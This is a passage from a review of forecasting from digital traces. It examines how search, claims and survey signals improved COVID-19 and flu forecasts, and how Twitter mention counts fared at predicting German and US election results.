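The second period, from June to September 2020, is more informative because the researchers had first submitted their method in early June and could apply it to later outbreaks. They used the first period to estimate how long after each signal an upturn in official figures tends to come, then applied those delays to the second. The method predicted 50% of upturns in cases two weeks ahead and 75% one week ahead. It did about ten percentage points better on downturns.

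However, the order of the signals changed between spring and summer. Doctors' searches were the last source to rise in 37 states in the spring but had the longest median lead over cases in the summer. GLEAM's median lead over cases shrank from 15 days to 1. Relying on whichever source came first in the spring would have been a poor choice in the summer, which is a good reason to combine several.

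Kogan and colleagues also counted how often a change in a signal came within the 30 days before the same kind of change in the official figures. Apart from doctors' searches, no single source had a recall above 0.6, while the combined indicator reached about 0.75. Precision was high, but a 30-day window makes high precision easier to reach when outbreaks are frequent. The results include no baseline that predicts the next upturn from case counts alone, so it is unclear how much warning the signals added.

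A follow-up, *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022), combined the internet data with data on outbreaks in neighbouring places and reported a real-time test in 97 US counties. The warnings often came one to six weeks before an outbreak, defined as the point when each infected person began consistently infecting more than one other.

### How much the signals improved COVID-19 forecasts

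McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, supplied a baseline that had been missing, a simple model built from case counts. They added one signal at a time to this model and measured the difference in forecast accuracy. They pointed out that a signal can rise and fall with cases, or even ahead of them, without improving a forecast, because recent case counts may already contain the same information.

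They divided the United States into 306 hospital referral regions, groups of counties whose residents use the same major hospitals. For each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, they forecast the number of new cases per 100,000 people, averaged over a week, 7 to 21 days ahead:

future cases = α + β₀ × (cases now) + β₁ × (cases 7 days ago) + β₂ × (cases 14 days ago)

The models with an extra signal had three more terms, for the signal's value on the current day, 7 days earlier and 14 days earlier. The researchers refitted every model each day to the latest 21 days of data from all regions. They fitted each equation seven times to predict seven points in the range of possible outcomes, such as the middle and the upper and lower limits. The plain model was a strong baseline, performing about as well as many of the leading entries in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the forecasts that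 the CDC used publicly.

Three of the five signals measured the share of doctor visits that were for COVID-19 or its symptoms, based on medical insurance claims. One came from a survey, run with Facebook, that asked people whether they knew anyone locally who was ill. The last was the volume of Google searches about losing the sense of smell or taste, symptoms that are far more specific to COVID-19 than fever is.

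McDonald and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to ranges of predictions and penalises ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome. Four of the five signals improved on the plain model, while one claims signal made almost no difference. Two other claims signals gave the largest gains for short-term forecasts, the survey gave the largest for long-term forecasts, and the searches gave a decent gain.

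Even the best model was only about 20% better than a baseline that assumed no change in cases, and only about 10% better for forecasts 21 days ahead. Most of the signals' benefit also faded at longer range, although the survey still helped at 21 days.

The researchers also tried to predict hotspots, which they defined as regions where cases had risen by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of the region-days they examined met this definition. All five signals improved the hotspot predictions, including the claims signal, which had not improved the case forecasts. To test whether any extra variable would have helped, the researchers replaced the signals with random draws from each signal's own history. The improvement disappeared, so the real signals contained information.

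The gains depended most on the phase of the epidemic and were largest when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, all the models' forecasts got worse and were typically too low. In those periods, two of the claims signals often did worse than the plain model, and only the search signal improved the average forecast.

McDonald and colleagues found a likely reason. The signals led cases more clearly when cases were falling or flat than when they were rising. This calls for caution about the median leads that Kogan and colleagues measured, although the two teams studied different signals.

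The benefit was also less clear for whole states than for smaller regions. State case counts are less erratic, so the plain model predicts them better and a signal can add less. This matters because official forecasts are usually made for states. McDonald and colleagues concluded that the signals gave clear but modest gains, and doubted that more sophisticated models would change this.

### Why revised data flatter a model

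Other health data, like the CDC's flu figures, change after publication. An insurance claim may reach the database weeks after the patient saw a doctor. A county may report hundreds of old cases on one day, which compilers later spread over the correct dates. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, the published case rate showed a spike in October 2020 until a major correction on 19 October lowered it and changed earlier figures too.

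A researcher who downloads the data a year later sees only the corrected version. If they test what a model would have forecast on 28 September, the figure for doctor visits that week includes claims that insurers processed in October, so the model uses information that nobody had at the time. The model is also trained on cleaner past data than a forecaster would have had.

The effect can be worse in live use. If the first, incomplete count of visits is usually 30% too low, a model trained on corrected counts will treat each new count as a fall in illness.

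The remedy is to keep every version of the data with its date of publication. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built a public database, COVIDcast, that does this. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes its "as of" feature, which returns the figures as they stood on a past date. McDonald and colleagues trained their models on these versions, then repeated the exercise with corrected data. With the corrected data, the models looked up to 10% better than they would have been in use.

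That is about as large as the whole advantage over the no-change baseline at 21 days. It also changed which signals looked best. Two signals from insurance claims that measured nearly the same thing performed almost equally on corrected data, but one was clearly better on the data available at the time because insurers revised its figures less.

The search signal was not fully tested under real-time conditions. Google did not begin publishing it until early September 2020, and released it at least a week late for the rest of that year. McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had been available immediately, reasoning that Google did not need to revise them and could have avoided the delay. The signal was also missing for about two thirds of the regions, because Google withholds small counts to protect privacy, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros. The gaps probably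 weakened the signal, while the assumption of no delay made it look better. Its gains during rises therefore show how search data might have helped forecasters in 2020 if Google had released it promptly.

Later corrections to the CDC's figures matter less for some models than for others. ARGO's accuracy hardly changed when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the figures as first published.

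Search data for past dates can also change. Google Trends calculates its figures from a sample of searches and draws a new sample every day, so two researchers who request the same history on different days get different numbers. Google also changes its methods. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang repeatedly downloaded search volumes for the same 161 flu-related terms for the United States and its regions. On 11 February 2024, 64% of the values were zero, which is what Google shows when too few people have searched for a term. Two weeks later, 84% were zero.

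### What online signals add today

Official data have improved since Google Flu Trends. Since 2021 the CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, has asked teams to predict flu hospital admissions instead of the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Hospitals have had to report these admissions since February 2022, and the figures come out weekly, about a week late. About 30 academic and industry teams take part, and the CDC combines their forecasts into one (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). In 2024–25 the teams forecast admissions one, two and three weeks ahead for the country, the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

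Search data could still help with the most recent week, for which hospitals have not yet reported. Djorno, Santillana and Yang, two of whom helped create ARGO, tested this on FluSight's hospital data from October 2022 to April 2024. They started with a standard model that predicted admissions one week ahead from past admissions alone, then added search data. The table gives each version's mean squared error divided by that of the model without search data.

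| Search data added | National | States (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Google Trends data | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Similar terms grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and long-term trends removed | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data made the forecasts worse overall and improved them in only four places. Grouping related search terms made the most difference. In Tennessee, the volumes for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were zero in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, respectively. When the researchers requested the combined volume for all three terms from Google, only 40% of weeks were zero. They smoothed the results using only past weeks, so that the forecasts didn't rely on data from the future. With all the processing steps applied, search data improved the forecasts in 88% of states.

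The evaluation was still retrospective and had only 80 weekly forecasts per place. The national improvement was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The model was also compared with a deliberately simple one rather than with the best FluSight entries.

Santillana's team has also competed in FluSight, and did well without search data. Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, report that the team's live forecasts finished fourth of 20 teams in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24. The main problem was that states had reported hospital admissions for only two seasons, both distorted by the pandemic, so the team used the CDC's older figures on flu-like illness to estimate admissions back to 2012 and trained its models on the longer record.

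In a later comparison on the same two seasons, a standard model had errors 11% to 22% smaller than those of a no-change baseline when trained on the longer record, but was at least 21% worse than the baseline when trained on the short one. The team tried models similar to ARGO but did not use them in its entries, and it lists search data among the things to add in future. These choices are not evidence that search data would have failed, because they were partly practical. In 2023–24 the team had 12 hours between the release of the data and the deadline.

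*Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study in which tweets about flu reduced the error of one-week-ahead forecasts by about 30%. But forecasters need constant access to the posts, and a platform can withdraw it by changing its rules. Deadlines are also a problem, because the text takes time to process and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub allowed one day between the release of the data and the submission of forecasts.

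Wang and colleagues instead used Facebook friendships to measure how closely states are connected, and gave more weight to hospital admissions in the states with the closest ties. When they reran the forecasts for the Omicron wave of 2021–22, their model was closer to actual admissions than the Hub's combined forecast, by an average of 27 admissions per state at 7 days ahead and 69 at 28 days. Unlike search data, friendships do not need to change in response to an outbreak to show where infections may travel.

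Even case counts, which do react to the outbreak, have not reliably improved forecasts of hospital admissions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* reports that in California and Massachusetts, trends in reported cases ran only marginally ahead of trends in admissions, and adding cases to a model gave no consistent improvement. A search signal that mostly duplicates the information in case counts is unlikely to do better.

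Wastewater gives a more direct early signal because infected people shed the virus whether or not they take a test or look up their symptoms. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) cites an analysis of 189 treatment plants in 2023–24 in which virus levels rose 2 to 12 days before hospital admissions, depending on the state and the plant. Search data could offer roughly the same lead over admissions figures that arrive a week late, but news coverage cannot inflate virus levels in wastewater.

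Forecasts further ahead may benefit more from the CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, the series that Google Flu Trends tried to estimate. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that these figures helped models predict hospital admissions, particularly three and four weeks ahead. The case for search data is now strongest for forecasts one week ahead, which cover the week that hospitals have not yet reported, and even there the data must be carefully cleaned first.

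## Party mentions on Twitter and the 2009 German election

According to Gayo-Avello, research on predicting elections from Twitter began with *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010). Tumasjan and colleagues counted the tweets that named each of Germany's main parties in the weeks before the federal election of 27 September 2009. They did not fit a model, but treated each party's share of the mentions as a prediction of its share of the vote. They concluded that the count "even comes close to traditional election polls". Election forecasters get only one result every few years, while flu forecasters can refit their models every week as new official figures arrive.

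### How the count worked

The researchers collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009, stopping eight days before the vote. Each tweet named at least one of the six parties in the German parliament or one of their prominent politicians. The parties were Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), the socialist Left party and the Greens. A tweet that named several parties counted once for each.

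The prediction takes a single division:

predicted vote share = tweets naming the party ÷ sum of these counts for all six parties

The CDU had 30,886 of the 102,666 mentions, or 30.1%. The researchers compared this with 29.0%, the CDU's share of the votes cast for these six parties.

| Party | Share of vote | Share of mentions | Error (points) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0% | 30.1% | 1.0 | 30,886 |
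| SPD | 24.5% | 26.6% | 2.2 | 27,356 |
| FDP | 15.5% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 17,737 |
| Left | 12.7% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 12,689 |
| Greens | 11.4% | 8.0% | 3.3 | 8,250 |
| CSU | 6.9% | 5.6% | 1.3 | 5,748 |

The parties' shares of Twitter mentions differed from their vote shares by an average of 1.65 percentage points, and both measures ranked the parties in the same order. Gayo-Avello calculated that predicting a repeat of the previous election's result would have given an average error of 3.75 points.

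The forecast from party mentions did not beat the polls. In the original paper, the last poll from each of six institutes had a smaller error than the forecast, with two below one point and four between 1.0 and 1.5. A longer version, *Election Forecasts with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011), gave the polls' errors as 1.1 to 1.7 points. The researchers did not give the polls' dates, and a poll from the final week would have had more recent information than the tweets.

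The forecast took no account of what the tweets said. The researchers used software to count emotional and other kinds of words in the text, but used the results only to compare politicians and parties. A tweet in their sample predicting that the SPD would soon dissolve counted towards the SPD's predicted vote, just as one urging people to choose the FDP counted towards the FDP's.

Tumasjan and colleagues were surprised that the method worked, because only 4% of the users in their sample wrote more than 40% of the messages and earlier counts of online activity had matched election results poorly. Small parties had too large a share of campaign blogs before Germany's 2005 election, and on a message board in British Columbia the party that won an absolute majority received only 27.2% of party mentions. The researchers argued that Twitter works somewhat like a financial market. Users weigh information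 when they choose whom to follow and what to retweet, so individual biases can cancel out. But the count made little use of this weighing, since a retweet added one mention and a tweet counted the same whether it went to ten followers or ten thousand.

### Adding the Pirate Party

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with tweets they had collected themselves. They found 178,825 mentions of the same six parties over the same dates, about three quarters more than Tumasjan and colleagues, who had not described their tweet collection in enough detail to account for the difference. The overall error was still similar, at 1.51 points.

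The two collections disagreed more than this suggests. The Greens had 8.0% of mentions in the original data, about three points below their vote share, and 14.2% in the new data, about three points above it. The SPD's error also changed direction. The new data ranked the Greens above the Left, which had won more votes, so the replication did not reproduce the match between the parties' ranking by mentions and their ranking by votes.

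Jungherr and colleagues then added the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had strong support online. The party was three years old and had never sat in parliament. It won 2% of the vote, or about 850,000 votes (Quack and Dobusch, 2009, *Pirate Parties Transnational Mobilization and German Elections*), well short of the 5% needed to enter parliament.

| Party | Mentions, six parties | Mentions, with Pirates | Vote, with Pirates |
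|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.6% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| CSU | 4.7% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| SPD | 22.6% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| FDP | 17.2% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Left | 12.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Greens | 14.2% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Pirates | not counted | 34.8% | 2.1% |

The Pirates had roughly 95,000 mentions, against 51,165 for the CDU, and would have won the election if votes had followed tweets. Including them raised the mean absolute error from 1.51 points to more than 9. Mention shares overestimated the Pirates' vote by 32.7 points and underestimated every other party's. Because shares must add up to 100%, the underestimates also total 32.7 points. The errors therefore sum to about 65.5 points, an average of 9.4 across the seven parties.

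### Moving the dates

Jungherr and colleagues also varied the collection period, leaving the Pirates out again so that the results were comparable with the original.

| Tweets from | Days | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 46 | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 38 | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 1.82 |
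| 3 to 19 September | 17 | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 10 | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3 | 3.34 |

Extending the count of party mentions to election day raised the prediction error by about two fifths, mostly because the predictions for the CDU and the FDP got worse. This counts against treating mentions as voting intentions, because intentions measured closer to the vote should normally predict it better.

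Still, the choice of dates mattered much less than the choice of parties. Even the three-day window had a smaller error than the 3.75 points from repeating the previous result. Any of the longer windows would have given an error of about two points, somewhat worse than 1.65.

### The reply, and which objections survive

In *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues maintained that their original conclusions were well supported. According to Gayo-Avello, they also said that Twitter data should complement polls, not replace them, and that the prediction method was not their paper's main finding. Gayo-Avello saw this as toning down the original claims. That criticism is only partly fair, since the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter "may complement" polls, although its title was *Predicting Elections with Twitter*.

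Tumasjan and colleagues stated that they included the parties represented in parliament. The same six parties sat there before and after the election, so anyone could have drawn up the list in August without knowing the result. This weakens the objection by Jungherr and colleagues that Tumasjan and colleagues had not explained their choice of parties. Jungherr and colleagues also argued that if the Pirates were left out because they had no chance, that judgement probably came from polls, and the method would then depend on polls. But a rule based on the outgoing parliament needs only the result of the last election.

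The rule is therefore defensible, but it makes the finding much narrower. Tumasjan and colleagues wrote that the mere number of tweets reflects voters' preferences, but they had shown only that mentions roughly matched the division of votes among established parties in one election. A forecaster using this rule could not predict whether a new party would get into parliament, which is one of the things people most want a forecast to tell them. The rule also excluded the Pirates, the party for which the method failed worst, and the researchers gave no reason why mentions should measure support for the Greens but not for the Pirates.

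The objection to the dates is harder to answer. Tumasjan and colleagues did not say why they started collecting tweets on a Thursday in mid-August or stopped on a Saturday eight days before the vote. Every other tweet-based election study in Gayo-Avello's review collected data until the election or the day before. Tumasjan and colleagues published no forecast before the election, so nobody can check whether they fixed the dates before they knew the result.

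In Jungherr and colleagues' data, the original dates gave the smallest error of the seven windows, as would be expected if someone had tried several and kept the best. But the original window is also the longest of the six that end on 19 September, and a longer window may average out more noise. The result therefore does not show that the original researchers chose the dates to flatter the method. A forecast published on 20 September would have shown that they chose the dates before the election result was known.

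### What a mention measures

In their 2011 article, Tumasjan and colleagues wrote that the number of mentions "merely measures the overall attention a party garners", but they also concluded that it reflected voters' preferences. Both can be true only when the parties that get more attention also have more support.

Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argued that Twitter mentions of a party often fail to measure support for it. A pollster asks everyone the same question about how they would vote. People who tweet about a party may be reacting to a debate, a scandal or someone else's tweet, and may name the party because they dislike it. Attention also changes much faster than support. In the summer of 2013 the FDP received 434 mentions on a typical day and 18,465 on its busiest, while the parties' poll standings changed only mildly.

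They criticised earlier researchers for checking only whether mentions agreed with votes. A proper test of a measure also checks whether it might be tracking something else that sometimes coincides with what it is meant to measure. The way to find out is to see whether the agreement holds when that other factor changes.

The researchers ran a test of this kind on the 2013 federal election. They counted mentions of eight parties in tweets by people who used Twitter in German, from 1 July to election day, 22 September, and used automated content analysis to estimate how many mentions were positive. The eight included Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a new party critical of the euro.

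| Party | Vote, 2013 | Share of mentions | Share of positive mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 34.1% | 16.1% | 6.9% |
| SPD | 25.7% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Left | 8.6% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Greens | 8.4% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| CSU | 7.4% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| FDP | 4.8% | 16.6% | 4.0% |
| AfD | 4.7% | 10.1% | 25.2% |
| Pirates | 2.2% | 14.0% | 38.3% |

The mean absolute error was 7.36 points for all mentions and 14.79 for positive mentions. Two other measures of positive mentions also gave errors above ten points. Using the 2009 result as the forecast would have given an error of 3.58 points (excluding the AfD, which did not run in 2009), and the polls were off by a little over one point.

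Twitter mentions were a poor guide to the vote for both the FDP and the Pirates, but for different reasons. The FDP is the case that best fits the view that mentions reflect attention rather than support. It had done badly in a state election in Bavaria shortly before the federal vote, and Jungherr and colleagues think the news coverage of this drove up its mentions. Counting only positive mentions reduces its share to 4.0%, close to its actual vote.

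The same correction makes the error far larger for the Pirates and the AfD, which together had 63% of the positive mentions and 7% of the votes. Much of what people tweeted about these parties was real support, but it came from a small group of very active users. Mentions can therefore be a poor measure of support because they aren't endorsements, or because the people endorsing a party differ greatly from the electorate. Better text analysis can only help with the first problem.

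Counting only the parties in parliament would not have made the method accurate in 2013. Applied to the same counts, this rule removes the AfD and the Pirates and leaves the six parties that Tumasjan and colleagues had used. The mean absolute error is then about 7.7 points, slightly worse than with all eight parties. The SPD comes first with 22.9% of mentions and the FDP second with 21.9%, ahead of the CDU with 21.2%, but the CDU won the election easily and the FDP lost all its seats. The comparison with 2009 isn't exact, because the 2013 data covered a longer period and were collected differently, but the original rule and formula produced an error more than four times as large as in 2009.

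### What a forecaster has to fix first

The German studies show that forecasters need to settle other choices before the vote besides the list of parties, the dates and a rule for new parties. Differences in how two teams collected tweets from the same weeks changed the Greens' share by six points. Treating the CDU and CSU, which form a single group in parliament, as one party cuts the mean absolute error in the original 2009 data from 1.65 to about 1.5.

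The unit of counting matters more. Counting people instead of tweets would stop a few heavy users from dominating, but people often name several parties, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. When Jungherr and colleagues compared these percentages directly with the 2013 vote, the error was 21 points. A forecaster would have to scale them, and different methods would give different forecasts.

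With two reasonable options for each of five such choices, researchers can produce 32 forecasts of the same election from the same website. If the errors range from 1.5 to 9 points, as they did for Germany in 2009, a small error reported after the vote is weak evidence for the method, even if the researchers acted in good faith.

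## Tweets and US elections, 2010 to 2012

Americans elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two years, so each election gives researchers hundreds of results to compare with tweets. The German studies had one result for each of six to eight parties. DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013), in *More Tweets, More Votes*, found that House candidates mentioned more often on Twitter tended to receive more votes in both 2010 and 2012. But researchers who tried to forecast House races from such data did worse than if they had always picked the incumbent.

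### More tweets, more votes

DiGrazia and colleagues took a random sample of about a tenth of all tweets from the three months before each election. They kept those containing the name of a Republican or Democratic House candidate, which left 113,985 tweets for 2010 and 428,984 for 2012. They dropped districts where a candidate had no major-party opponent, leaving 406 races in 2010 and 389 in 2012. A candidate's tweet share was the percentage of the tweets about the two rivals that named that candidate. For 2010 the researchers fitted this equation:

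Republican share of the vote = 37.04 + 0.268 × (Republican tweet share) + error

A Republican with 60% of the mentions could expect 53.1% of the vote, and one with 40% could expect 47.8%. In 2012 the weight on tweet share was 0.288, almost the same as in 2010. Unlike the German counts, this method does not equate a share of the mentions with the same share of the vote.

The researchers then added facts about each district in 2010, including whether the Republican was the incumbent and how well John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, had done there in 2008.

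| | Tweet share alone | With the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Points of vote per extra point of tweet share | 0.268 | 0.022 |
| Points of vote for a Republican incumbent | not included | 11.06 |
| Points of vote per extra point for McCain in 2008 | not included | 0.776 |
| R² | 0.26 | 0.92 |

More than nine tenths of the apparent effect disappeared once the model included the other variables. It then predicted only 2.2 points more for a Republican with all the mentions than for one with none. Compared with an even split of mentions, tweets could move the estimate by at most 1.1 points, so they could change the predicted winner only where the rest of the model predicted a near tie.

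Even the remaining 0.022 may partly reflect incumbency. The researchers coded incumbency as 1 for a Republican incumbent and 0 for everything else, which groups Democratic incumbents with open seats. A Democratic incumbent is likely to get more mentions and more votes than a Democrat running for an open seat, and the estimate for tweet share can include that difference. There is no 2012 estimate that includes the other facts, because the states had redrawn their districts and matching data were not yet available.

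All of these figures measure in-sample fit, because DiGrazia and colleagues estimated the weights and calculated R² on the same 406 races. They could have properly tested the 2010 equation by using it to predict the 2012 results, but they fitted a new equation to 2012 instead. The similar weights suggest that the relation held up fairly well between the two elections, but a relation that explains a quarter of the variation is a poor basis for a forecast.

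Fabio Rojas, one of the four researchers, made a much bolder claim in the *Washington Post* in August 2013, before the paper's final version came out. He wrote that their Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of 406 competitive races. Washington Monthly's *How Not to Publicize Your Research* (2013) pointed out that the newspaper article later gave the total as 435. The blog post *Some analysis of tweet shares and “predicting” election outcomes* (2013) reported that the model had matched 92.5% of the 406 races. That model included incumbency and the other facts, and its score was also in-sample. The 404 may have come from adding the 29 races without a major-party contest to the roughly 375 correct ones.

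The researchers counted any race with candidates from both parties as "competitive". HuffPost noted that the Rothenberg Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, had considered just over 100 House seats less than safe in 2010. In *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares* (2013), the political scientist Jonathan Nagler observed that the researchers' own graph showed many Republicans losing with more than half of the mentions. *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* argued that the study still needed to compare the full model's accuracy with and without the tweets.

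In *The Tweets-Votes Curve* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman thought the researchers had the equation backwards and proposed predicting tweets from votes. The election result measures support that a candidate already had during the campaign, and well-supported candidates get talked about more than fringe ones. DiGrazia and colleagues include a similar explanation among several, suggesting that strong candidates attract attention from opponents as well as supporters. If this is right, tweet share is mostly an indirect measure of a candidate's strength, which incumbency and past votes measure better.

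### Six Senate races

Metaxas and colleagues tested two published methods on six highly contested US Senate races in 2010, the special election in Massachusetts in January and five races in November. One method counted mentions, as Tumasjan and colleagues had done in Germany. The other used a list of positive and negative words to label each tweet, then counted both praise for a candidate and criticism of the opponent as support for that candidate.

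Counting mentions and analysing sentiment each picked the winner in three of the six races, no better than chance. The mean absolute error was 17.1 points for mentions and 7.6 points for sentiment. Incumbents ran in three of the races and won them all. Counting mentions correctly predicted two of those wins, and analysing sentiment predicted one.

Six races are too few to show that the methods are worthless. A method that was right 70% of the time would get three or fewer of six races right about a quarter of the time. Contested races are also harder to predict than typical ones. But the errors were far too large for the methods to give useful estimates of vote share, and a researcher who looked only at the Massachusetts data could easily have reported a success.

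| Tweets collected in Massachusetts | Coakley (Democrat) | Brown (Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Six days before the election | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Election day (20 hours) | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| After the election (10 hours) | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| All tweets | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Two-candidate vote | 47.6% | 52.4% |

The complete collection of tweets gives the right winner and comes within a percentage point of the result, but only because it includes the many tweets about Scott Brown sent after he won. The tweets sent before the election pointed to a win for Martha Coakley.

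The sentiment method correctly predicted Brown's win before the vote, with an error of only 1.1 points, so Metaxas and colleagues tested whether it could recognise support. They labelled 2,259 tweets by people in Massachusetts by hand. The software's labels matched theirs on 36.85%, little better than choosing at random among positive, negative and neutral. They also ran it on 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against Coakley, and it labelled 369 positive and only 344 negative. The accurate Massachusetts estimate therefore owed a good deal to luck, as the 19.8-point error in Delaware suggests.

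A method's success in one election may also be a poor predictor of its success in the next. Metaxas and colleagues cite earlier work on Google searches and congressional races in which the best group of predictions was right 81% of the time in 2008, while the same group was right 34% of the time in 2010.

### Trained on 2010, tested on 2012

Huberty built a model on one election and published its forecasts before the next, a test that DiGrazia and colleagues had not run. The model used the words of the tweets, and Huberty did not assume which words were good or bad for a candidate.

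Huberty's program searched Twitter each day for mentions of every Republican and Democratic House candidate, and collected about 260,000 tweets covering 313 districts for 2010. Huberty filtered out irrelevant messages, such as those about a sportscaster who shared a California candidate's name. The program replaced candidates' names with a label for their party and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in the tweets about each race. Machine-learning methods then found the combinations of word pairs that best matched the 2010 results. One version predicted the Democratic share of the vote, and the other predicted only the winner.

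The most useful pairs mostly indicated who held the seat, such as "congressman" followed by the label for the Democratic candidate. Others concerned current issues, including "hcr" (health care reform). In effect, the model started with the incumbent and adjusted for what people were discussing.

Huberty first tested the model on 2010 data that had not been used to fit it. For 2012, Huberty released the code in advance and published daily forecasts. A programming error corrupted the last several days' predictions and had to be corrected. The table gives the share of winners predicted correctly.

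| Election | Party holding the seat | Races | Vote-share version | Win-or-lose version | Incumbent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democrats | 200 | 82% | 86% | 69% |
| 2010 | Republicans | 113 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| 2012 | Democrats | 159 | 86% | 85% | 90% |
| 2012 | Republicans | 189 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 2012 | New open seats | 21 | 67% | 67% | none |

In Democratic seats, the win-or-lose version of the model was 17 percentage points more accurate than the incumbency rule in 2010 and 5 points less accurate in 2012. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 86% to 85%. The incumbency rule became much more accurate because Democrats lost about 62 of these 200 seats in 2010 but only about 16 of 159 in 2012. Across all the seats with an incumbent party in 2012, the model predicted roughly ten fewer races correctly than the incumbency rule.

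The 2010 test was out-of-sample, but the held-back districts came from the same election and shared its national mood and arguments about health care. A word pair that signalled trouble for a Democrat in Ohio probably signalled it in Pennsylvania too. The test therefore showed that patterns found in some districts applied to others that autumn, but it could not show whether they would still apply two years later. Huberty concluded that the part of the model based on incumbency still worked in 2012 and the adjustment for everything else did not.

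Huberty (2015), in *Can we vote with our tweet?*, extended the argument to Germany and other democracies. Huberty wrote that every known method based on social media had failed when used for true forecasts. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, Huberty argued, because the people who tweet are not a stable or representative sample of voters, and tweets contain too little information about their authors to correct for that. The record up to then supports the claim that existing methods had failed better than the claim that better algorithms would not help. Huberty's own evidence from the House covers only one pair of elections, the first of which was unusual. A model trained on several elections might have learned which signals last, but Twitter was too new for anyone to try that.

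### Tweets between polls

*Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp, 2017) makes the strongest case that tweets can supplement polls. The study used 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign to train a model on more than 100 million political tweets whose state of origin was known.

The data were tweets from 24 states between 1 September and election day, according to O'Connell (2016), *Want the most telling presidential polling data?*. The model was used to find, among thousands of words, those whose use rose and fell with the polls. There were far more words than polls to learn from, so, like ARGO in flu forecasting, the model needed a method that kept only the useful words. With a weight for each word, it could estimate from any day's tweets in a state how a poll there would have come out, including on days and in states without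 polls.

This approach avoids the worst problem of counting mentions. The model needs only some words whose use changes when the polls change, whoever writes them. It can therefore work even if Twitter users do not resemble voters and the word "Romney" does not mean support for Mitt Romney.

The test also resembled real use. In Beauchamp (2014), *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter*, an earlier version of the work, the model was always trained on past data and scored on later polls, with the training period moving forward through the campaign. The model tracked differences between states and changes within them, and it predicted short-term changes in the polls more accurately than past polls alone did. According to O'Connell, it worked best during and just after presidential debates, and it picked up the surge towards Romney after the first debate and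 the movement back.

How impressive this is depends on the baseline. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) describes Beauchamp's as a straight line fitted to the previous three weeks of polls and extended forward. Such a line is easy to beat just after a trend reverses, because it continues in the old direction. The 2016 paper ran a similar test on that year's contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, predicting the *New York Times* polling average seven days ahead. Its Twitter measure worked for more than two months without retraining, though some of the lead probably came from the polling average, which moves slowly because it includes older polls. Still, in both studies Twitter data helped most when the polls changed direction, which is when a forecaster with only old polls is most likely to be wrong.

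The evidence from the election result is much weaker. O'Connell reports that the model predicted all but two of the states correctly, but only Indiana and North Carolina voted for a different party in 2012 than in 2008, so assuming that every state would vote as it had last time would also have missed only two. *The Predictive Power of Social Media* (2014) did worse than this baseline. It reported that the sentiment of tweets could predict the outcome in 76% of states, and called Twitter a powerful source for predicting elections.

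Beauchamp's model still depends on polls. It needs them to identify which words matter, and it needs new ones as the campaign moves on to other subjects. It also inherits any error that the polls share. In states without polls, its estimates cannot be checked until the votes are counted. The model gets more information from a set of polls, which is valuable where polls are scarce and expensive. Beauchamp's work does not contradict Huberty's finding that social media had failed to forecast elections, since it mainly tested whether tweets could predict the next polls.

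Others have tried to make the sample representative. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used a large language model to infer the background and voting behaviour of account holders before the 2020 election. They then estimated each state's vote by adjusting for the make-up of its population, much as pollsters do.

### Why the design changes the answer

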